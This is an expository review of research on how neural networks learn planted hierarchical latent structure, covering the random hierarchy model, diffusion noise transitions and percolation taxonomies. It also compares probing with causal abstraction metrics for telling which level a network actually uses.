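Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model, a compositional world whose macro level is a class label. The designer builds it in four steps:

1. Choose the number of classes, n_c, the number of levels, L, and an alphabet of v symbols for each level.
2. For every class, pick m random strings of s symbols from the highest alphabet. These strings are synonyms, because they all stand for the same class.
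3. For every symbol in that alphabet, pick m random strings of s symbols from the alphabet below, and continue down to the lowest level. Two different symbols never share a string.
4. To generate a sample, pick a class and replace it with one of its synonyms. Then replace each symbol in the result with one of its own synonyms, and so on to the bottom.

The learner sees the bottom string and, during training, the class, but it doesn't know the rules. Unlike the 64-particle world, this one has no copying errors, so anyone who knows the rules can work out every latent from the bottom string.

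In a world with three levels, strings of two symbols, and n_c = v = m = 8, each sample is a row of eight symbols. Generating one takes seven choices among eight synonyms, so each class has 8⁷ possible rows and the eight classes together have about 16.8 million.

### How many examples reveal the synonyms

A learner can solve this world by finding the synonyms, which are bottom pairs with the same parent. It can then replace each pair with a single symbol, which halves the length of the row, and repeat this until it reaches the class.

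Within each class, synonyms occur equally often, because the rules treat them alike. Pairs with different parents almost always have different class frequencies. The learner can therefore group the pairs by counting, once it has enough examples to tell real differences from chance.

A simplified version of the argument by Cagnetta and colleagues compares two quantities for a pair at a fixed position:

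- **Signal.** Starting from a class, one choice among m synonyms at each of the L levels determines the pair, so there are m^L routes, or 512 in the example. They lead to mv = 64 possible pairs, an average of eight routes each. Because the rules are random, the actual number typically differs from the average by about √8, or 35 per cent.
- **Noise.** With P training examples, each combination of class and pair turns up about P/(n_c m v) times, or P/512 in the example. The relative chance error in that count is one over its square root.

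The signal matches the noise when the two averages are equal:

P/(n_c m v) = m^L/(m v), so P = n_c m^L

In the example, P is 8 × 8³ = 4,096, which is one possible row in every 4,096. The alphabet size v cancels out.

The researchers then measured how many examples real networks need before their error on new data falls below a tenth of the error from guessing. For convolutional networks with one more layer than the world has levels, this number closely matched the formula. Deep fully connected networks gave similar results, but two-layer networks needed a large fraction of all possible rows.

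To check that the networks relied on these correlations, the researchers built worlds in which every low-level string was equally common in every class. Deep networks then did little better than guessing, even when trained on more than 90 per cent of the possible rows, except when the alphabet was very small. This strongly supports the explanation. The researchers also applied the formula to CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and got a plausible range of about 1,000 to 30,000 examples. The CIFAR10 result is much weaker support because they had to guess m and L, and the range is very wide.

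### The levels arrive together

Cagnetta and colleagues tested which levels a network had learned by swapping synonyms at one level and measuring how much each layer's activations changed. In the world with eight symbols and three levels, the network became insensitive to swaps at all levels at about the same training set size.

Once a network treats the bottom synonyms as one symbol, the world it has to learn has one level fewer. By the formula, that world needs only 8 × 8² = 512 examples. The network already has several thousand, so it has enough data to learn the higher levels as soon as it has learned the lowest.

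The order appears across the network's layers instead. Layers from the second onwards are insensitive to swaps at the lowest level, those from the third onwards are also insensitive to swaps at the next level, and so on.

The result also favours the task account. The networks stopped responding to the choice of synonym, which does not affect the class, even though they were wider than necessary.

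*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn such worlds from roughly m^L examples when trained one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the input. The proof works because the class correlates with low-level strings, so the lowest layer can learn something useful before the layers above have learned anything. Each layer learns a substitute for the true rules, which generally can't be recovered from inputs and class labels alone, and the next layer can use that substitute.

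The proof shows that building from fine to coarse is enough, but not that ordinary training works this way, because the researchers imposed the order. They also matched the network's structure to the tree and assumed the tree's branching factor was known.

### Blank spaces between the symbols

A drawing of a dog still shows a dog if its lines shift slightly. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) builds this property into the random hierarchy model by adding blanks. Each informative symbol sits at a random position among s₀ blanks, and a blank produces only blanks at the level below.

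The blanks increase the number of examples a network needs. For a locally connected network, which has separate weights for each patch of the input, this number contains the factor (s₀ + 1)^L. For a convolutional network, which uses the same weights for every patch, the factor is (s₀ + 1)². With one blank per symbol, going from three levels to six raises the locally connected network's factor from 8 to 64, while the convolutional network's stays at 4.

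The networks became insensitive to small shifts at the same training set size at which they became insensitive to synonyms, so the blanks did not make the networks learn the levels at different times. The difference between the two architectures fits the simplicity account's view of an architecture as a description language. In that view, a rule that applies everywhere has a short description if the network can represent it once.

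### A different target changes the order

Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, use the same kind of world but train the network to predict the last symbol of a row from the others, so the target is now at the micro level.

Two symbols in the same row are related through their nearest common ancestor. For each level higher that ancestor is, the path between the symbols gains two links and their typical correlation becomes m times weaker. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so detecting the weaker correlation directly takes about m² times as many examples, or 64 times when m is 8. A network can reduce this number by using groups of symbols to infer their latents, but nearby symbols are still the easiest to learn from.

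The theory therefore predicts that networks learn this hierarchy one level at a time, from the bottom up. The paper also reports that convolutional networks improve faster with more data than transformers do, the architecture behind most language models. Convolutional networks reuse weights across positions, which gives them access to stronger correlations.

In the same type of world, networks can thus learn the levels together when the target is the class, or from fine to coarse when it is a single symbol. However, in earlier experiments cited in the 2025 paper, neither transformers nor recurrent networks consistently preferred a hierarchical explanation when a non-hierarchical one also fitted the training data.

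### Turning up the noise

The amount of noise added to a single sample can change which levels survive in it. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, used a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They added a chosen amount of noise to a photograph, let the model remove it and compared the result with the original.

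A little noise changed only details, such as a leopard's eyes. At a certain noise level, the image's class suddenly changed. Beyond that level, some details of the original could still survive in an object of a different class. In one case, a car became a sofa, and the shape of the car's headlights reappeared in the armrests.

The researchers checked this pattern on 10,000 images by comparing a separate image classifier's activations before and after. As noise increased, similarity in the early layers, which respond to local details, declined gradually. Similarity at the output fell sharply about halfway through the noise range, to below that of the early layers.

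The random hierarchy model helps to explain the sharp change. Suppose an ideal denoiser knows all the rules and gives the correct value of each bottom symbol a probability of

p = 1 − ε + ε/v

where ε measures the noise. When ε is 0 the denoiser is certain, and when ε is 1 it can only guess. One level up, the average probability of the correct symbol is approximately

p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)]

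Here f = m/v^(s−1) is the fraction of possible strings that the rules allow. Applying the formula once per level gives the probability of the correct class.

If sf is less than 1, the result depends on whether p starts above a threshold. If it does, each level corrects errors in the level below, because most wrong strings break the rules. Otherwise, errors build up until the class can only be guessed. One world in the paper has v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, so f is 0.25 and the formula puts the threshold at a noise level of about 0.73.

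If sf is greater than 1, even slight noise destroys the class in a deep enough world. This applies to the world with eight symbols. Its rules allow every pair, so an error never produces an illegal string that would reveal it.

Bottom symbols don't have such a threshold, because each has its own noisy observation no matter how many levels lie above it, so some details can remain after the class is lost. A convolutional network trained on a seven-level world showed the same crossover in its activations.

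The redundancy account correctly predicts that a coarse latent can survive moderate damage to the parts. But noise limits the evidence about one sample, not the learner's storage or parameters, and the ideal denoiser already has the rules built in. The theory therefore describes what anyone could recover, not what a small network would learn. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) reports the same kind of transition in both language and images. The thesis also finds that the number of examples diffusion models need to learn these grammars grows only polynomially with the length of the data.

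### Growing a taxonomy

According to the classic idea of progressive differentiation, a network learning a taxonomy separates broad categories first and divides them later. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analyzed this mathematically in 2019 using deep linear networks. These networks learn the strongest patterns of variation first, and in a simple taxonomy the strongest patterns separate the broadest categories.

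Brill and Carlson (2026), in *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability*, offer a richer planted taxonomy. Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when someone fills the sites of a grid at random. At a critical density the clusters come in every size, and in a space with many dimensions they are essentially trees, with no loops. Simulating such a grid directly is impractical, so the researchers generate equivalent data as follows:

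1. **Choose the cluster sizes.** Add points one at a time. Each new point starts a cluster with probability 1/3 and otherwise joins an existing one, with larger clusters proportionally more likely to gain it.
2. **Build a tree of latents.** Arrange the points of a cluster in a random circle, each as its own block. Pick a random point, link it to a random point in the next block and merge the two blocks. Continue until one block remains. Each merger creates a latent that covers every point in the merged block.
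3. **Place the points in space.** Take a random step from each point to its linked neighbours, so that linked points lie close together.
4. **Set the targets.** Draw a random value for every latent. A point's target is the sum of the values of all the latents that cover it, divided by the square root of their number.

A network receives a point's position and has to predict its target. One dataset was a single cluster of 200,000 points, in which about 560 latents cover a typical point. The other started with two million points in many clusters, and the researchers dropped clusters with fewer than 500 points. They trained one fully connected network on each dataset. Both networks had three residual blocks, with width 256 for the single cluster and 512 for the many clusters.

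The table shows R², the share of the variation in the targets that each method explained:

| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Copying the target of the nearest point | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Trained network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

The researchers treat the nearest-point method as an estimate of the best achievable result, so the networks had learned the task well.

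They then trained probes to read the value of each latent from the activations. To measure a latent's statistical weight, they divided the number of points it covers by the square root of the size of its cluster. This weight is proportional to the latent's expected contribution to the prediction error. In the single cluster, the top latent has a weight of 447, while a latent that covers 2,000 points has a weight of 4.5.

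Probe error fell as a latent's weight rose, roughly following a power law, but showed no such trend with the latent's depth in the tree. Coarse latents were therefore the easiest to read, as progressive differentiation would suggest, but there are several possible reasons. A latent with more weight matters more to the target, has more training examples, and may be easier to read from the positions alone. Probes on the raw input did worse than probes on the activations, but the gap narrowed for the heaviest latents, so the network's processing helped most with the finer ones.

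The probes measured finished networks, so they don't show which latents the networks learned first. The probes also showed no clear trend across layers, in sharp contrast to the random hierarchy model. Brill and Carlson suggest that the network may not build its answer level by level. Their target doesn't require it to, because a network can compute the terms of a sum in parallel, whereas a class in the random hierarchy model depends on combinations of combinations.

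### A global latent and a flat control

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, built a sequence world with a control that removes only its macro level. Each sequence has 128 tokens, divided into 16 segments of eight:

- A global latent with four possible values applies to the whole sequence.
- Each segment has a local latent with 16 possible values, and the global latent makes some of these much more likely than others.
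- The first six tokens of a segment depend only on the local latent, and the seventh is a fixed cue.
- The eighth token depends on both latents, with a weight of 0.8 on the global one and 0.2 on the local one.

To predict the eighth token well, a model has to combine evidence about the global latent from several segments. In the flat control, the eighth token depends only on the local latent, so earlier segments don't help. The researchers kept the vocabulary and the segments the same, and rejected any hierarchical world in which earlier segments reduced the uncertainty about the eighth token by less than 0.08 nats (0.12 bits).

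They trained ten pairs of small transformers, one of each pair on each world, and looked for three behaviours known from large language models:

- **Induction heads** find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it.
- **Function vectors** are activations that summarise the earlier context. Adding them to a model that hasn't seen that context makes the correct answer more likely.
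- **The Hydra effect** occurs when later parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers have disabled.

All three were much stronger in the hierarchical world and close to zero in the flat one, and the differences were highly significant. However, the Hydra effect was weaker when the researchers disabled whole layers instead of single attention heads, and that result was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

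The matched control makes this good evidence that the global latent produced these behaviours. The researchers also claim that hierarchy is absolutely necessary for them, but they tried too few flat worlds to support that. The experiment also provides little evidence about the order of learning, because none of the three metrics measures either latent directly.

They state a theorem that any finite-capacity model that minimizes prediction error must combine evidence about the global latent in this way. The proof starts from the best possible predictor. A model too small to match that predictor might predict better by dropping the global latent, so the theorem doesn't establish what such a model would keep.

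In a larger experiment, Rohweder and colleagues trained a transformer with 17 million parameters on an artificial language whose documents contain sections, paragraphs and sentences. By about 4,000 steps, roughly a fifth of the way through training, the model had learned which tokens could legally come next. Its activations reflected the structure of whole sentences only later, when about 90 per cent of the links in the true parse trees could be recovered from the best layers.

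This fits the bottom-up order that Cagnetta and colleagues predict for next-symbol prediction. The measures may explain part of the delay, since training directly rewards predicting legal tokens but not arranging activations like a parse tree. The researchers also link the two stages to two sharp drops in the training loss. That evidence is doubtful because, according to the caption of their loss chart, the two drops occur in a model trained on text without a hierarchy.

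### When a compositional world is learned from the top

The 64-particle world shows that a compositional hierarchy does not have to be learned from the bottom up. If we write each particle as +1 or −1, the correlation between two particles is 0.64 in the same cluster and 0.41 in different clusters. The strongest pattern in the data is the sum of all 64 particles, which estimates G and accounts for 44 per cent of the total variance. Each of the seven patterns that distinguish the clusters accounts for only 3.4 per cent. A deep linear network trained to reproduce the particles should therefore learn the macro level first.

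The random hierarchy model differs because its correlations weaken much faster from one level to the next. With m = 8, moving the common ancestor of two symbols up one level makes their typical correlation eight times weaker. In the 64-particle world, the same move weakens the correlation by only about a third, and the 56 particles outside a given cluster are numerous enough to make up for that loss.

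A small network can drop the fine level and keep the coarse one in the 64-particle world and in a taxonomy, but not in a random hierarchy. In the 64-particle world, it can estimate G by adding up the particles, without representing any cluster. In the random hierarchy model, a network that confuses the bottom strings has lost the evidence it needs for the class.

### The missing test of size

A network may gain a level because it has more parameters, more examples or more training time. The main experiments differ in which of these they can separate:

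| Experiment | Parameters | Training examples | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and colleagues, class labels | More than enough | Varied | Until the training loss reached zero |
| Brill and Carlson, percolation | One size per dataset | One amount per dataset | Probes only after training |
| Rohweder and colleagues, global latent | One size | New sequences at every step | Measured every 200 steps |

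The experiment with class labels isolates the effect of data, because the networks had ample width and trained until they fitted their examples. In the sequence world, longer training also meant more data, so a behaviour that appeared late could have needed more training or more data.

None of these experiments shows the effect of parameter count. In the 2023 study, Cagnetta and colleagues widened their networks until further width stopped helping. That was sensible for measuring the effect of data, but it leaves out networks too small to learn every level. The two percolation networks differed in width and the two transformers differed in size, but the networks in each pair also learned different datasets, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size. Sclocchi and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers of several widths and depths, but the photographs they used had no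 planted levels.

Depth is a partial exception, since two-layer networks failed on random hierarchies that deeper ones learned from a few thousand examples. Widening a two-layer network did not fix this, so the result concerns the arrangement of parameters rather than their number.

The missing experiment would train networks of many widths on one planted hierarchy, starting with networks too small to learn all of it. In the world with eight symbols, a researcher could fix the training set at 40,000 examples, about ten times the predicted requirement, and train every network until it stopped improving. Synonym swaps would show whether narrow networks lose all the levels together, as networks with too little data do, or one at a time. On percolation data, the same sweep would show whether wider networks add latents in order of statistical weight and still learn the coarse ones that narrower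 networks learn.

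## How to tell which level a network uses

Training networks of many widths on one planted hierarchy would show little without a reliable way to tell which levels each network chose. Researchers usually use a probe, but a probe can detect a level that the network didn't choose, either because a coarse variable can be computed from fine ones that the network kept or because the network contains information it doesn't use.

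### A readable cluster average with no effect

Suppose a network receives 64 particles as input and must output particle 17, one of the eight particles (17 to 24) in cluster 3. Its hidden layer has 64 units, each of which copies one particle, and its output copies unit 17. A researcher trains a linear probe to read the average of cluster 3 from the hidden layer. The probe puts a weight of 1/8 on each of units 17 to 24 and makes no errors, but it would do just as well on the raw input.

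The average has no effect on this copying network's output. Changing particles 18 to 24 from 1 to 0 while leaving particle 17 at 1 lowers the average from 1 to 1/8, but the output stays the same. Changing only particle 17 lowers the average only to 7/8, but the output flips.

Another network has the same hidden layer, but its output unit adds up units 17 to 24 and switches on when the total is more than 4. This counting network does use the average, because any two patterns with the same average produce the same output. The two hidden layers are identical, so no probe of them could distinguish the networks.

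*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for saying that part of a system represents a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first condition.

In trained networks, too, the information that probes can read from a layer may not be the information the network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision networks that count objects, where the count is a macro variable much like the cluster average. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the network that represent the objects, but replacing those activations no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, replacing the activations did change the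 answer, but probes could recover little about the count, so a researcher who relied on probes would have picked the wrong layer.

*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) found a similar delay in a network that infers how expert its conversation partner is. A probe read the partner's expertise best at layer 8, but changing the encoded expertise there had no effect. It began to influence the output only near layer 36. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probes recovered many variables from networks that solve Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Removing the directions the probes found did either little damage or about as much as removing random directions.

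A probe can even succeed when the network doesn't represent the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech that really detects how common a word is, since the two are correlated. It also warns that a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise. In the 64-particle world, a probe for G could score 90 per cent by reading a single cluster bit.

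### Causal abstraction

To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something inside it and see what happens. Causal abstraction makes this precise. It compares a low-level system, such as a network, with a high-level account of how the system works. A coarse-graining τ translates low-level states into high-level ones. The account is a valid abstraction if, for every high-level intervention and every low-level intervention that matches it,

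high-level prediction = τ(low-level outcome)

One account of the counting network is that its output switches on when the number of 1s in cluster 3, the high-level variable, is more than four. Under this account, the output should be on when the number is set to five. Eight particles can form 56 patterns with five 1s, and the consistency condition requires the network to switch on for all of them, which it does.

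Suppose a network gives particle 17 a weight of 3 and every other particle a weight of 1, and switches on when the weighted total is more than 5. If five particles are 1 and particle 17 is among them, the total is 7 and the output is on. If particle 17 is not among them, the total is 5 and the output is off. The high-level account fails for this network because the number of 1s is the same in both cases but the output differs.

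Interventions can expose differences between networks that ordinary data almost never reveal. On samples from the 64-particle world, the lopsided network gives the same answer as the counting network about 99 per cent of the time, because in most clusters nearly all the particles match. If the researcher sets the eight particles to every possible pattern equally often, the networks' answers differ 22 per cent of the time.

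In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim (2024) use the term "abstract invariance condition" for the requirement that states grouped together must have the same effect. Their example is a simplified model of heart disease in which two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, are each either high or low. The risk is 90 per cent when only LDL is high and 10 per cent when only HDL is high. Total cholesterol is the same in both cases, so a model based on the total cannot predict the effect of changing it. The difference between LDL and HDL meets the condition because it separates these two cases and groups only states with equal risk.

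They also show that an account can match every observation and still be wrong about interventions. In their model of a drug trial, 85 per cent of patients who take both doses recover, but only 50 per cent would recover if everyone had to take both. This is because the drug helps only wealthier patients, who are more likely to take both doses. A coarse model that includes only treatment and recovery can reproduce all the observed frequencies and still wrongly predict that 85 per cent would recover if both doses were compulsory.

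### Measuring how far an account is from valid

Real accounts are rarely exact, so researchers need a score. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, propose the causal abstraction error (CAE). It is an average over many random interventions:

CAE = average of D(high-level prediction, τ(low-level outcome))

D measures how different the two results are, for example by their squared difference. In the top-down version, the researcher takes these steps for each intervention:

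1. Pick some high-level variables at random and set them to random values.
2. Pick a random low-level state that matches those values.
3. Run both models, coarse-grain the low-level outcome and compare it with the prediction.

A bottom-up version starts with a random low-level state instead. Both versions give zero for exactly the same accounts, but they can score flawed ones differently.

The CAE also tests the variables that an account leaves out. A researcher who omits a variable assumes it has no effect on the behaviour being explained. In some runs, the test randomly disturbs the omitted variables, and any resulting change in the outcome raises the error. For example, the account of the counting network omits the 56 particles outside cluster 3. If the network also used those particles whenever cluster 3 was tied, disturbing them would raise the error.

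### Ten systems and six hidden flaws

Méloux and colleagues tested the CAE and more than thirty other metrics on ten simulated systems with well-established high-level explanations. They included:

- a gas of 128 particles, explained by the ideal gas law or the more detailed Van der Waals equation
- the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets, explained by its temperature, external field and overall magnetization
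- a small transformer compiled from a program that ranks numbers
- the MOS 6502, a microprocessor from the 1970s, simulated down to its transistors.

The others were a predator-prey simulation, two models of heat flow, a gene network and two electronic circuits. For each system, the researchers also made broken versions, for example by using the wrong temperature exponent in the gas law or by fixing one bit of the processor's main register at 0.

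A good metric should give valid explanations a low error and broken ones a high error. Causal metrics separated the two best. Metrics based on matching outputs, sensitivity to inputs or information content, including probe accuracy, did not separate them consistently. A score based on the information bottleneck gave high errors even to valid explanations. The task account concerns what a learner keeps, not whether an explanation of it is correct, so the score's failure doesn't count against that account.

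The researchers then built six explanations with flaws that ordinary observations would not reveal. In one, the true system doubles its input and adds 3. The flawed explanation triples the input, multiplies by two thirds and adds 3, so the final answer is always right and only the intermediate value is wrong. The table compares the CAE with interchange interventions, a common method that copies an internal state from one run into another and checks the output:

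| Flaw in the explanation | Interchange interventions | CAE without the test of omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a resource that affects the prey population | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Omits a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Has a wrong intermediate value that a later step corrects | Missed | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a side effect as a cause | Detected | Detected | Detected |
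| Is wrong only about a state that normal inputs never produce | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Treats a cause as a side effect | Missed | Detected | Detected |

Only the full CAE detected all six flaws. This is good evidence that testing omitted variables matters. The poor results for other kinds of metric are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the flaws to be invisible without interventions. The ten main systems add little support for the test, because most of their explanations leave out nothing that the test could disturb. The gene network is the only clear exception. One of the circuits may be another, but the paper contradicts itself about it.

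For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a valid explanation from a broken one almost every time. The gas needed more because its simulated measurements vary more from run to run. Flaws that show up rarely also take more interventions to detect. In the ranking transformer, a flawed explanation was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest, so the number of interventions needed was about 2.5 times the length of the list. Network size made no further difference, which is encouraging for testing larger models.

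### Several levels can be valid at once

The CAE can show that an account is valid, but not that it describes the right level. Méloux and colleagues explained the 6502's transistors in two ways, one using logic gates, which combine bits, and the other using instructions, such as adding a number to a register. Both accounts count as valid. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers compared all the simulations by the values in the processor's registers and never used individual gates as variables. But even a comparison that included the gates would give no reason to reject either level.

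Validity carries over from one level to the next. Under suitable conditions on how the researcher samples the interventions, Méloux and colleagues prove that

CAE(micro to macro) ≤ CAE(micro to meso) + CAE(meso to macro)

If the errors on the right are 0.03 and 0.04, the error on the left is at most 0.07. All three are below 0.10, the researchers' limit for a valid explanation. So a good meso account and a good macro account of it tend to both pass.

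For the counting network, accounts based on all eight particles, the number of 1s, or the majority bit alone are all valid. An account based on the number of 1s is not valid for the lopsided network, because it merges states with different effects. A consistency test can therefore reject a level for being too coarse, but it accepts a finer description whenever the system still has the details.

The score can sometimes rank two accounts at the same level. At low density, the ideal gas law and the Van der Waals equation both had errors below 0.06. As density rose, the ideal gas law's error grew sooner because the law leaves out the size of the particles and the forces between them. But both equations use the same macro variables (pressure, volume and temperature), so this comparison tests their accuracy, not the choice of level.

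Méloux and colleagues leave to future work the question of which valid account is at the appropriate level. For a limited learner, part of the answer is to test the network at the point where the limit applies. In the 64-particle world, every network receives the particles as input, so a micro account is always possible there. After a one-bit bottleneck, no account can include all eight cluster bits, so a researcher who tests there is testing which information the network kept.

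### What a fair test needs

Researchers should fix the predictions before they train any networks. Otherwise, a defender of the redundancy account could choose the parts after training and claim success whether the network used G or the cluster bits. The other accounts leave similar choices open.

The researcher also has to decide which translations between the network and the planted latents to allow. Geiger and colleagues discuss a proof by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the translation, a network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. A contrived enough translation could therefore find any planted level. But too strict a limit can miss an algorithm the network does implement. In one network trained to compare pairs of objects, researchers found no groups of units that matched the steps of the expected algorithm until they rotated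 the activations of a hidden layer. Allowing rotations and other linear maps is a reasonable compromise, if the researcher then checks the result on inputs not used to find the map.

**Interventions have to target each planted latent separately.** If a researcher compares a sample in which G is 0 with a fresh one in which G is 1, between six and seven of the eight cluster bits will usually differ too. An effect of the clusters could then pass for an effect of G. More careful changes to the input avoid some of this confusion:

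| Change to the input | Particles | Cluster bits | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a copying error to another particle in the same cluster | Change | Same | Same |
| Exchange the contents of two clusters with opposite bits | Change | Change | Same |
| Flip all 64 particles, as if every latent had flipped | Change | Change | Change |

A bottleneck that holds only an estimate of G should respond to the last change alone. One that holds the cluster bits should respond to the last two, and one that holds every particle should respond to all three.

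No change to the input can alter G alone, because G affects the particles only through the clusters. To find out whether the network represents G separately, the researcher has to replace the activations that carry G and leave those that carry the cluster bits unchanged. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), such interventions should be complete, removing all the information about the target, and selective, leaving unrelated information alone. An incomplete intervention can make a level look unused if the network has a second copy of it, and an unselective one can make a level look important by damaging another level.

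How important a high-level state seems also depends on how the effect of disabling it is measured. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* disabled this state in a maze-solving network and found that the accuracy of individual tokens hardly changed, but the share of valid paths fell by 32.5 percentage points.

**The levels should have equal entropy or be equally easy to learn.** In the 64-particle world, G has an entropy of 1 bit, the eight cluster bits together have about 4.7 bits, and the particles have about 34.7 bits. A small network may therefore keep G because it has the lowest entropy, not because it is the coarsest variable.

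Latents with equal entropy may not be equally easy to learn, because one may be much harder to compute than another, as parity is harder than majority. A designer could train a separate network to report each latent and adjust the noise until all of them need the same number of examples. The adjustment must preserve the redundancy that one of the accounts relies on, which the designer could do by having the macro latent influence many particles weakly and each meso latent influence a few strongly. If an exact match is impossible, the designer can build one world where the macro level is easier to learn and another where the meso level is easier. A network that picks the easier level in both worlds is not choosing by coarseness.

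**A report should include the levels that the network dropped.** The accounts differ on whether a network with 64 units will keep every particle, only the cluster bits or only G. A probe could read G in all three cases, so telling them apart requires checking whether the network dropped the cluster bits and the individual particles.

It is harder to show that a network lacks a level than to show that it has one. In the middle layers of the counting networks, for example, probes missed information that mattered. The researcher should therefore run the same probes and interventions on a network built to contain the level. If they detect the level there but not in the trained network, a flaw in the method is unlikely to explain the difference. A matched world without the level, like the flat control for the sequence world, guards against the opposite mistake of finding a level that was never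 planted.
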